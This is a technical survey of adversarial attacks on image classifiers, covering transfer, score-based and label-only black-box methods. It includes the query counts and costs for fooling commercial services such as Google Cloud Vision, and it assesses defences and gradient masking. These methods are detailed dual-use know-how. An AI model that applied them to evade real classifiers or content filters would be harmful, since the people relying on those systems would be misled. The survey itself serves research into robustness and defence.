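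Small transformations can make an adversarial example harmless, so one that survives them depends less on exact pixel values. Xie and colleagues suggest that such an example lies in a wider region of wrong answers, which other networks are more likely to share. They left testing this hypothesis to later work. A higher p improved transfer but made the attack less successful on the surrogates, which supports the comparison with overfitting.

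The table gives their success rates at a budget of 15/255, with either Inception v3 alone or six networks as surrogates. The target was never among the surrogates.

| Attack | Inception v4, one surrogate | Defended Inception-ResNet v2, one surrogate | Inception v4, six surrogates | Defended Inception-ResNet v2, six surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.4% | 8.8% |
| Resizing and padding | 35.5% | 2.8% | 67.9% | 30.4% |
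| Momentum | 36.6% | 4.7% | 65.9% | 15.8% |
| Both | 63.9% | 7.0% | 80.6% | 39.4% |

The two methods were about equally useful against the undefended network, and they worked much better together. With six surrogates, resizing alone fooled the defended network almost twice as often as momentum alone. Resizing also helped Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is of a different kind, raising its success rate on Inception v4 from 5.7% to 16.8%.

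Xie and colleagues also rebuilt the competition's three leading defences and three baseline networks. Combining resizing with momentum raised the average success rate across all six from 66.4% to 73.0%. The attack had used the three baselines as surrogates and already fooled them more than 90% of the time. On the three defences alone, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%.

### Averaging over altered copies

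With random resizing, each step uses one version of the image, and momentum combines the gradients over many steps. Other attacks average several gradients within a single step, or approximate that average.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) optimises the perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the image. To avoid computing a gradient for each copy, it assumes that a shift of a few pixels barely changes the gradient. Averaging over the copies is then the same as smoothing one gradient with a kernel, a small grid of weights. If three neighbouring entries of the gradient are 2, −1 and 2, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, the middle entry becomes 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which has the same sign as its neighbours.

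The smoothed perturbation depends less on the exact regions the surrogate uses to recognise the object, which may differ from those that defended networks use. Combined with random resizing and four ordinary surrogates, the method fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting* (2021) suggests that smoothing and resizing work well together because resizing produces horizontal and vertical stripes in the gradient, which survive smoothing better than finer patterns do. The paper therefore combines gradients from several ranges of image size.

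*Nesterov steps and scaled copies.* *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) makes two changes to MI-FGSM. First, it computes the gradient at xₖ + αμgₖ, where the accumulated momentum is leading, rather than at xₖ. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), this captures how the slope is changing, so the attack can adjust its direction early.

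The other change is to average the gradients from several copies of the image, each with its pixel values multiplied by a different constant, such as ½ or ¼. This darkens the copies without resizing them. The network's loss stays similar on them but its gradients differ, so each copy acts somewhat like an extra surrogate. The paper calls this "model augmentation". The paper does not establish why networks tolerate the scaling, but suggests that batch normalisation may compensate for it.

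The gradient at a single point may reflect a small ripple in the surrogate's loss. Variance tuning, from 2021, averages the gradients at sampled points near the current image, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference back as a correction. If the gradient for a pixel is −1 at the image but averages 2 nearby, the correction is 3 and the corrected gradient is 2. In the form that Wang and colleagues give in their 2026 review and benchmark, the corrected gradient is the neighbourhood average, in which ripples tend to cancel out.

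Admix, also from 2021, adds a faint copy of an image from another class to the original and averages the gradient over several such mixtures. The original image dominates each mixture, so its label still applies, but the attack has to work on a wider range of inputs than resizing or darkening would give.

### The attacks on equal terms

Each new paper chose its own surrogates, targets and rival attacks. Wang and colleagues reran more than 100 attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The table shows their results averaged over three undefended convolutional networks and four undefended vision transformers. The three defences are adversarial training, a denoiser of the type that won in 2017, and purification, which cleans images with a diffusion model. All the attacks except BIM include momentum.

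| Attack | Gradients per step | Convolutional | Transformers | Denoiser | Purification | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | One | 29.3% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | One | 49.6% | 22.8% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| Nesterov step | One | 54.9% | 24.7% | 18.2% | 12.7% | 40.8% |
| Smoothing with a kernel | One | 47.9% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 32.3% | 41.7% |
| Resizing and padding | One | 64.8% | 40.5% | 42.0% | 19.9% | 41.4% |
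| Scaled copies | Several | 62.2% | 38.3% | 35.6% | 17.7% | 40.8% |
| Variance tuning | Several | 65.0% | 46.7% | 47.5% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Admix | Several | 75.1% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 41.8% |
| Several resizings | Several | 91.1% | 65.3% | 74.8% | 35.6% | 45.5% |

The gains from momentum and random resizing are the best established. Both techniques compute one gradient per step, as BIM does, and both improved transfer to convolutional networks and transformers. Resizing raised MI-FGSM's success by 15 percentage points on convolutional networks and 18 on transformers. The Nesterov step added much less. Smoothing the gradient made attacks slightly less successful on undefended networks but more than doubled their success against purification defenses.

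Variance tuning and Admix did even better on undefended networks, but part of their advantage may come from extra computation. The benchmark fixed the number of steps but not the number of gradients computed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses.

They also found that some newer attacks had seemed better only because their papers didn't compare them with strong alternatives. Two gradient-based attacks published after variance tuning, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9% over all networks, including the surrogate, compared with 52.7% for variance tuning. AI-FGTM did worse than plain MI-FGSM, which averaged 38.3%. Many attacks that transform the image also failed to beat the version with several resizings, which averaged 68.1%.

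Smaller differences in method can also distort comparisons. Some papers test images stored with more precision than an ordinary image file allows, so their results don't show whether the attack still works after rounding. Newer published weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the old ones, so results from two papers on the same network may not be comparable if the papers used different weights.

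The choice of defended target made an even larger difference. The papers on momentum and random resizing used ensemble adversarially trained networks, which offer little protection once an attacker has their weights. When Xie and colleagues included the defended Inception-ResNet v2 among their surrogates, BIM fooled it 96.4% of the time. In the 2026 benchmark, the adversarially trained network misclassified 39.7% of BIM's images and 41.8% of Admix's, so five years of improvements added about two percentage points. The metric counts every wrong answer, including images that this network would have misclassified without an attack, and these may make up much of both figures.

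OPS, which combines many random transformations with random perturbations, had the highest average success rate in the benchmark. It fooled the convolutional networks 98.7% of the time, the transformers 94.8% and the adversarially trained network 60.9%. Like the other averaging attacks, it needs many gradients per step.

### Flat regions, features and generators

Some attacks look for a region where the loss is high throughout, rather than for the highest single point. Suppose one altered image has a loss of 5 on the surrogate, but a slight further change could lower it to 1, while another has a loss of 4 that no slight change lowers below 3. An ordinary attack would keep the first image, but an attack called reverse adversarial perturbation would keep the second, because it maximises the lowest loss that a slight change can produce. The target's loss surface differs a little from the surrogate's,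 so a broad region of high loss is more likely than a narrow peak to exist in both. MEF, another attack of this type, scored 93.6% on the benchmark's convolutional networks and about 82% on its transformers, the best result among attacks that change only how they compute the gradient.

Other attacks disrupt features in the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of its final answer, on the theory that different networks share more of these features. Their success depends heavily on which features they disrupt. FIA, a well-known method, weights each feature by its average gradient over randomly masked copies of the image. It improved on MI-FGSM by about 10 points on convolutional networks but by only 2 on transformers. BFA, which tries to separate features peculiar to the surrogate from those that other networks share, reached success rates of 90.4% on convolutional networks and 73.5% on transformers.

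An attacker can train a network, called a generator, to produce perturbations. Training takes time, but the generator can then alter a new image in one pass without computing any gradients. One generator, LTP, is trained to push the surrogate's internal features as far as possible from their original values. It fooled the convolutional networks 99.0% of the time and the transformers 78.9%, but the adversarially trained network's error rate was only 41.1%.

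Attacks made by generators transfer less well between architectures when the generator may change only a few pixels. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, tested generators that alter about 10% of an image's pixels by up to 10/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the generator GPG fooled five other convolutional networks 33.0% of the time on average, but five transformers only 9.1%. GPG's training penalises changed pixels with a fixed weight. Song and Jung instead adjusted the weight after each pass through the training data, based on how many pixels the generator was changing. The rates rose to 42.1% and 13.5%, and the generator changed slightly fewer pixels.

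Song and Jung found another unequal comparison. Earlier papers limited only the average number of changed pixels, so a generator could change more than 10% of the pixels in difficult images. When Song and Jung applied the limit to each image, GPG's success rate over all ten targets was 8.0%, below the 13.6% of a gradient attack that it had beaten under the looser rule. With the adjusted penalty, generators again outperformed gradient attacks.

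### The choice of surrogate

Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 transfer poorly to an adversarially trained target. *Defense That Attacks* measured this by training 36 types of network adversarially and comparing them with ordinary versions. The main test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, including convolutional networks and transformers. Its attack averages gradients over increasingly bright copies of the image, much as the scaled-copy attack does, and has a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means better transfer.

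| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarially trained surrogates produced attacks that transferred better to both standard and adversarially trained targets, with the largest improvement on the adversarially trained ones. This was also true when the attacks transferred between convolutional networks and transformers, in either direction. However, the adversarial training used a perturbation budget of only 2/255, while the attacks used 16/255. Even at 5/255, direct PGD reduced the accuracy of all these networks to 12.8% or less. The results therefore don't show how a network trained to withstand 16/255 would fare against these attacks.

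The 2026 benchmark supports the idea that changing the surrogate can work where changing the search does not. The DRA attack fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the directions in which images become more or less typical of their class. DRA raised the adversarially trained target's error rate to 70.8%, the highest in the benchmark, and fooled the transformers 82.0% of the time.

Attacks can transfer between convolutional networks and transformers in both directions, although examples made with plain MI-FGSM transfer poorly between them. Adaptive Token Tuning rescales the gradients in each layer and drops some image patches. Examples made this way on a vision transformer fooled four convolutional networks about 70% of the time and three other transformers about 75% of the time.

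These improvements do not always work well together. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing, one of the most reliable ways to improve transfer with an ordinary surrogate, reduces transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained. An attacker who switches to a robust surrogate may therefore need to stop using random resizing.

### Reaching a chosen class

Making an unseen network give one particular wrong answer remained much harder. The winning team in 2017 saw no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it attacked several widely used networks directly and relied on defenders having built on them. The team scored 40.2%, compared with 20.0% for the best baseline. Every targeted attack in the contest failed completely against at least one defence.

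Part of the problem was the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as a targeted attack succeeds on the surrogate. The loss's derivative with respect to the target class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is that class's probability, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.001 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.999. Unless the attack rescales each gradient, early steps dominate the momentum and later ones have little effect. The Logit Attack of 2021 maximises the target class's logit instead, so the derivative is always 1. It also runs for 300 steps, whereas the 2017 winner used 20 or 40. The extra steps keep raising the logit after the surrogate already predicts the target class, which fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that high-confidence examples transfer better.

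Wang and colleagues gave all their iterative targeted attacks 300 steps, so their benchmark does not show how much the extra steps contributed. The Logit Attack reached the chosen class 19.6% of the time on the three convolutional networks and 10.8% on the four transformers. CFM, which mixes features from unaltered images into the surrogate's layers, raised these rates to 54.7% and 42.4%. The best result in their comparison, 82.8% on the convolutional networks and 73.7% on the transformers, came from L2T, a general method that learns which image transformations to combine at each step, although Wang and colleagues write that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform those designed for untargeted ones.

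None of this carried over to the adversarially trained network, where every targeted attack except OPS succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. OPS is listed at 45.2%, but it reached the chosen class on only 19.7% of images for VGG-16, which has no defence, so the 45.2% figure needs checking.

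## From 2017: attacks that query a model for its scores

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate resembles the target, and it rarely produces a chosen class. Score-based attacks avoid both problems by estimating the target's own gradient from the probabilities it returns. In 2017, attacking one ImageNet photograph this way took hundreds of thousands of queries. By 2019 it took one or two thousand, and attackers who also had surrogates later needed a few.

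### One pixel value at a time

Let f be the loss that the attacker wants to change, computed from the target's scores. The slope of f for pixel value i is approximately

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where h is a small step and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. If h is 0.01 and the two queries give losses of 1.03 and 0.97, the slope is 0.06/0.02 = 3. This is the finite-difference method.

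Inception v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, so estimating the full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two per value. At 20 milliseconds per query, one gradient takes about three hours, and an iterative attack may need hundreds.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids computing the full gradient. The attack, named after zeroth-order optimisation (optimisation that uses only a function's values), repeatedly picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates them. It minimises the same kind of objective as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the attacker cannot see the logits, so ZOO uses the gap between the logarithms of two probabilities. This equals the gap between the two logits because softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same sum.

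For large images, ZOO searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which cuts the number of unknowns to 3,072. If progress stalls, it moves to a finer pattern and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

On CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attack always succeeded, with an average L2 change of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Its targeted attack succeeded 96.8% of the time, while Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, run on a surrogate model, succeeded only 5.3% of the time. On Inception v3, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs within 384,000 queries each, but its changes were about three times as large as the white-box attack's. A targeted attack that turned a bagel into a "grand piano" needed about 3.9 million queries.

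### Averaging random directions

A second approach changes all the pixel values at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* used natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates the gradient as

g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Each of the n directions uᵢ is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, one for every pixel value, and σ sets the size of the step. The attack steps forwards and backwards along each direction, multiplies the direction by the slope it finds, and averages the results.

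Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, −1), which the attacker cannot see. With σ = 0.01, moving the image by σ times the direction (1, 1) raises the loss by 0.02, and moving it the opposite way lowers the loss by 0.02. The slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2, and multiplying it by the direction gives (2, 2). The direction (0.5, −1) has a slope of 2.5, which gives (1.25, −2.5). The average of the two results is (1.625, −0.25). This estimate has the wrong magnitudes, but its signs match the true gradient's, and an L-infinity attack uses only the signs. The NES attack then runs PGD with this estimate in place of the gradient.

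Using four queries saves nothing when an image has two pixels, but NES can still stop after a few dozen when there are 268,203 values. The estimate is then very rough, and with 25 random directions its cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.01. Over many steps, however, the random errors tend to cancel, while the part that points along the true gradient adds up.

An attack can also succeed when many of the gradient signs it uses are wrong. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested a single gradient-sign step on ImageNet with ε at 0.05. The step used the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. It still fooled the network on more than 60% of images.

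SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method from 1992, differs from NES mainly in using directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned SPSA into an attack and found little difference between it and NES. They attacked a ResNet-50 that had 75% accuracy on unaltered images, with a budget of 2/255. With 2,048 slope estimates per step, both methods reduced accuracy to 2%, while ZOO reduced it to 43%. They ran ZOO without its coarse patterns or its focus on important regions, so the 43% figure understates how effective ZOO can be.

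### Reusing what the attacker already knows

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. Ilyas and colleagues argued that it is close to the best method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Their proof relates NES to least squares, a standard way of fitting unknowns to measurements. The proof's bound is too loose to show that the two methods give nearly the same estimate with 100 queries, but they do, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

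Attackers do know something in advance, though. When Ilyas and colleagues followed an NES attack on ImageNet, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tended to have similar gradients. Their attack uses both facts. It borrows from bandit optimisation, the study of choices where one learns only the result of the option tried. The attack keeps a running guess v at the gradient and repeats four steps:

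1. Move the image a short way along v.
2. Choose a random direction u and form two alternative guesses, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small constant.
3. Query the target once for each alternative, to see which raises the loss more.
4. Shift v towards the better one, by an amount that depends on the difference, and keep it for the next round.

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so v has one entry per colour for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels. This reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of 36, to about 7,500.

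With an L-infinity limit and at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images and the bandit attack on 4.6%. A version of the bandit attack that reused the previous gradient but didn't use tiles failed on 11.6%, though it averaged slightly more queries than NES (1,781 compared with 1,735). These averages cover only successful attacks, so a method that succeeds on harder images can have a higher average. On the images where NES also succeeded, the bandit attack averaged 1,214 queries without tiles and 703 with them.

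### Keeping any change that helps

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, dropped gradient estimation. Their attack, SimBA, picks a random direction from a fixed set and adds a small step in that direction to the image. If the probability of the true class falls, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help, it moves on to another direction. On average this takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction.

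The directions are perpendicular to each other and SimBA never uses one twice, so no change can undo another. After T accepted steps of size 0.2, the L2 norm of the total change is 0.2√T, so 400 accepted steps give a norm of 4.

In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. Another version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth wave patterns that spread across the whole image. These come from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. In a test on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a step lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the smooth patterns, but for only 73% of the single-pixel changes.

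In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT used a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the pixel version. But smooth patterns don't suit every image. SimBA-DCT failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

### Random squares

Square Attack, from 2019, also keeps only the changes that improve the loss, but each change covers a square patch of the image. In its L-infinity form, each step picks a random square and moves each colour inside it up or down by the full budget ε. The squares start large and shrink over time. Using the full budget everywhere makes sense for the same reason as in FGSM.

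Squares work well against convolutional networks because the first layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Changing a single pixel affects each sum through only one of the filter's weights, but the effects of changing all the pixels under the filter can add up.

A square also contains more complete filter positions than other shapes of the same area. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels contains 16 complete 3 by 3 windows, while a strip of 3 by 12 pixels contains 10 and 36 scattered pixels contain none. The bandit attack's tiles and SimBA's smooth waves exploit a similar property, since they also change neighbouring pixels together.

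### Comparing query counts

The table gives results on ImageNet. "Mean" and "median" refer to queries per image. The last six rows have no common budget, so the L2 figures in the last four are the average size of the change.

| Attack | Tested by | Network | Goal and size of change | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Chen and colleagues | Inception v3 | Untargeted, average L2 of 1.20 | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
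| NES | *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* | Inception v3 | Targeted, L-infinity limit of 0.05 | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted, L2 limit | Mean 2,193 | 89.9% |
| Bandit attack | Ilyas and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted, L2 limit | Mean 993 | 90.3% |
| NES | Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted, L2 of 8.27 | Mean 28,174 | 85.4% |
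| Bandit attack | Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted, L2 of 5.00 | Mean 5,251 | 80.5% |
| SimBA | Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted, L2 of 3.98 | Mean 1,665, median 944 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted, L2 of 3.06 | Mean 1,283, median 582 | 97.8% |

The two tests on ResNet-50 gave very different query counts. NES averaged 2,193 queries in the test by Ilyas and colleagues and 28,174 in the test by Guo and colleagues, while the bandit attack averaged 993 and 5,251. Ilyas and colleagues stopped every attack at 10,000 queries, which keeps the average low, and had tuned both methods on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues used the default settings for the rival attacks. They also measured changes in the L2 norm, although the original NES attack limits the largest change to any one value. SimBA is clearly efficient, but the table does not show that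 it needs 17 times fewer queries than a well-tuned NES attack.

The median query count is often more informative than the mean, because a few difficult images can take thousands of queries while most take far fewer. SimBA-DCT needed only 36 queries for one photograph. The count also depends on the network, and some images on Inception v3 took SimBA more than 10,000 queries.

### Google Cloud Vision

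Commercial services return less information than the attacker has in these experiments. Google Cloud Vision, which labels photographs, returns a short list of labels with confidence scores that do not add up to 1. If the attacker's chosen label is not on the list, the attacker has no score to improve.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* gets around this by starting from a photograph of the target class, so that the target label is on the list from the beginning. The attack then alternates between moving the image as close to the original photograph as it can without losing the target label from the list, and using NES to raise that label's score. On Inception v3, with only the top label and its probability visible, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as with full scores.

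The same attack made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers "dog", with a score of 91%. It changed each pixel value by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this image took about 20,000 queries.

Those queries would cost about $30 at the price Guo and colleagues gave in 2019, $1.50 per 1,000 images. A million queries to an image filter from Clarifai, another commercial service, would have cost $2,400 in 2018. These prices would hardly deter an attacker who needs only one image, but attacking thousands would be expensive.

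Guo and colleagues used SimBA to attack Google Cloud Vision, trying to remove the top three labels from each of 50 photographs. The attack succeeded on 70% of them within 5,000 queries, or $7.50, per image. In one case, the service labelled a picture of camera equipment "weapon" and "gun".

A service can also make its scores less useful to an attacker by rounding them. Suppose a probability has a slope of 3 for some pixel value, and the attacker uses ZOO's step of 0.0001. The probabilities from the two queries then differ by 0.0006. If the service rounds to whole percentages, both queries will usually return the same number, giving an estimated slope of zero. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes truncating the scores or adding noise to them as an easy defence against score-based attacks.

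But rounding does not remove any adversarial examples. An attacker can take larger steps, use a surrogate or rely on the predicted label alone, though that takes more queries. Lee and colleagues' own defence instead looks for the long runs of similar images that such attacks send. They tested it against several attacks, including SimBA and Square Attack.

### Starting from a surrogate

A surrogate's gradient takes no queries to compute, but it may point the wrong way for the target. Hybrid attacks use it as a first guess and correct it with queries, which measure the target directly but give little information each time. In the bandit attack, for example, v could start as the surrogate's gradient instead of zero.

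Even a poor guess at the gradient can save many queries. On an image with 268,203 values, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.002 with the target's gradient. A surrogate's gradient with a similarity of 0.1 is as accurate as an NES estimate from about 2,700 random directions, which would take 5,400 queries.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses queries only to choose how to combine surrogates. Its method attacks a weighted group of surrogates, sends the result to the target, and adjusts the weights if the attack fails. With 20 surrogates and each pixel value changed by at most 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, it fooled Google Cloud Vision on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries each. TREMBA, an earlier hybrid, needed 8. At the 2019 price, 2.9 queries cost less than half a cent.

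This attack had an easier task than the earlier ones on the same service. Any change to the top label counted as a success, even a switch between Google's overlapping labels, such as from "dog" to "dog like mammal". Getting an image of skiers labeled as a dog, or removing three labels at once, is harder. The low query count also excludes the work of obtaining and attacking 20 networks, although the attacker can reuse those networks for every new image.

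### How queries expose gradient masking

PGD uses exact gradients, so it should find adversarial examples at least as often as an attack that only reads scores. If the score-based attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues call this strong evidence of gradient masking and recommend comparing the attacks image by image as well as on average.

Score-based attacks can succeed here because they measure how the loss changes over a distance, while a gradient gives the slope at a single point. Suppose a small ripple in the loss makes the exact slope for a pixel −1. If brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.03 and darkening it by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.02, the finite-difference slope is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. PGD would darken the pixel, while SPSA would correctly brighten it. Score-based attacks also work when a defence includes a step with no usable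 gradient.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to break two defences of this second kind. The first compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. On ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 15% against transferred examples and 0% against SPSA. The second, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to move an image towards those to which the model assigns a higher probability. This takes a long calculation, through which gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%, although the test covered only 100 images because the defence was slow to run.

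Adversarial training passed the same test. A network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA for a network trained with extra unlabelled images.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a less clear-cut case in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by rewarding correct guesses. One of these networks kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for an ordinarily trained version. That score was suspiciously high because the L2 budget was 7.0, about four times the length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value. In a test that included Square Attack, both networks scored about 12%.

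Zou and colleagues attribute the 12% to Square Attack, but a stronger gradient attack had already reduced the network's accuracy to 17%. The results also decrease in the order the test runs its attacks, and two of them are identical, so each figure probably counts only the images that survived every attack up to that point. If so, Square Attack fooled the network on just under 2% of images after the gradient attacks had failed on them. Most of the apparent robustness came from testing with a weak version of PGD. Zou and colleagues conclude that their training disrupts the search for adversarial examples but doesn't remove them.

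A defence can pass this check and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that networks that behave randomly defeat most score-based attacks, because querying the same image twice can return different scores. This variation can hide the small differences that the attack tries to measure.

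## From 2017: attacks that see only the predicted label

A service can hide its scores and return only a label. Attackers can then no longer estimate a gradient by comparing scores, but they can still trace the boundary between two labels. The first attack to do this on large image classifiers, in 2017, used about 1.2 million queries per photograph. By 2019, 20,000 queries were enough to find changes that averaged less than one step on the 255-step scale of pixel values.

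### Starting from a mistake

Suppose brightening one pixel lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.89. A score-based attacker learns that the change helps, but an attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both times. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the attacker's objective becomes a step function, flat except for a jump at the boundary. A small change therefore gives the attacker information only near the boundary, where it can flip the label.

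Label-only attacks start from an image that the model already gives a wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and move it towards the original. Random noise usually works as a starting point for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack starts from a real picture of the target class. Every image that the attack keeps still gets a wrong label, so the attacker can stop at any point, and further queries only make the change to the original smaller.

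### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Take a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original image unchanged.
2. Query the model. If it gives the original label, discard the step and try another.
3. Otherwise, move a short way towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if it still fools the model.

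For example, from an L2 distance of 10, the attack might step sideways by 1 and then inwards by 0.1, which leaves it at about 9.9. If the boundary were flat, about half of the sideways steps would stay on the misclassified side. The attack shortens these steps when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them when half or more do. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way and stops when they have shrunk almost to zero.

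On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the Boundary Attack's median change was about a third smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and 15% larger than DeepFool's. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradients. Many of the Boundary Attack's queries only refined a change that was already hard to see. In one targeted example, people could clearly recognise a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still classified the image as a dalmatian.

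Because distillation leaves the decision boundary in place, the attack also worked on defensively distilled networks, where FGSM failed completely. The attack's changes to the images were 8% larger than on ordinary networks for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues then attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. For a few images, such as a Shell logo, they found changes as small as those on ImageNet. Most images needed an average change of 0.03 to 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, which sometimes left slightly noticeable noise.

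### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards a step whenever the model returns the original label, although that answer also helps to locate the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer. Each round of their attack has three parts:

1. Find the boundary by binary search. Query the image halfway between the current adversarial image and the original, keep the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 1/1024 of the line's length.
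2. Query random points close to the boundary and use their labels to estimate the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Step in that direction. If the result does not fool the model, halve the step until it does.

The estimate in the second part is

g ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b,

where x is the image at the boundary, each of the B directions u_b is a random list of numbers scaled to length 1, and δ is a small distance. The function φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the point and −1 if it does not. The sum therefore adds the directions that lead to an error and subtracts those that do not.

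For an image with two pixels, the best direction might be (0.8, 0.6), which the attacker cannot see. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lead to errors, while (−0.8, 0.6) does not. Adding the first two, subtracting the third and dividing by 3 gives (0.6, 0.13), which has a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the best direction. With thousands of pixels, the attack needs many more directions. It uses 100 in the first round and more in later rounds.

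Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label is usually more common than the other. If 60 of 100 points fool the model, the average of φ is 0.2. HopSkipJump makes the estimate less noisy by subtracting this average, which changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.2. If the distance δ is too small, nearly all the points fall on the same side of the boundary, and if it is too large, the boundary's curvature distorts the estimate.

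### Searching over directions

Cheng, Le and colleagues had already found a way to turn labels into a quantity with a slope. For a direction θ, their Opt attack defines

r(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

This is the distance from the original image to the boundary along θ. It usually varies smoothly with θ, so the attack can estimate its slope by finite differences and look for the direction with the shortest distance. The model itself doesn't have to have a gradient. Cheng, Le and colleagues used the method on boosted decision trees, which have none, and found imperceptible changes within 30,000 queries.

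But each value of r takes a separate binary search, often with tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reduced this to one query. Suppose the boundary is 4.00 away in the current direction. The attacker turns the direction slightly and queries the model with the image 4.00 away in the new direction. If that image fools the model, the boundary must be closer in the new direction; otherwise, the attacker treats the new direction as worse. Sign-OPT combines 200 such results to choose how to turn, then measures the new distance properly.

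*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for L-infinity attacks without estimating slopes. It considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, like the signs in an FGSM perturbation. It starts with every entry at +1 and flips the signs in large blocks, then in smaller and smaller ones. After each flip, it queries the model once, with the image at the best distance found so far along the new direction. It runs a binary search only if that image fools the model, because otherwise the flip cannot have helped.

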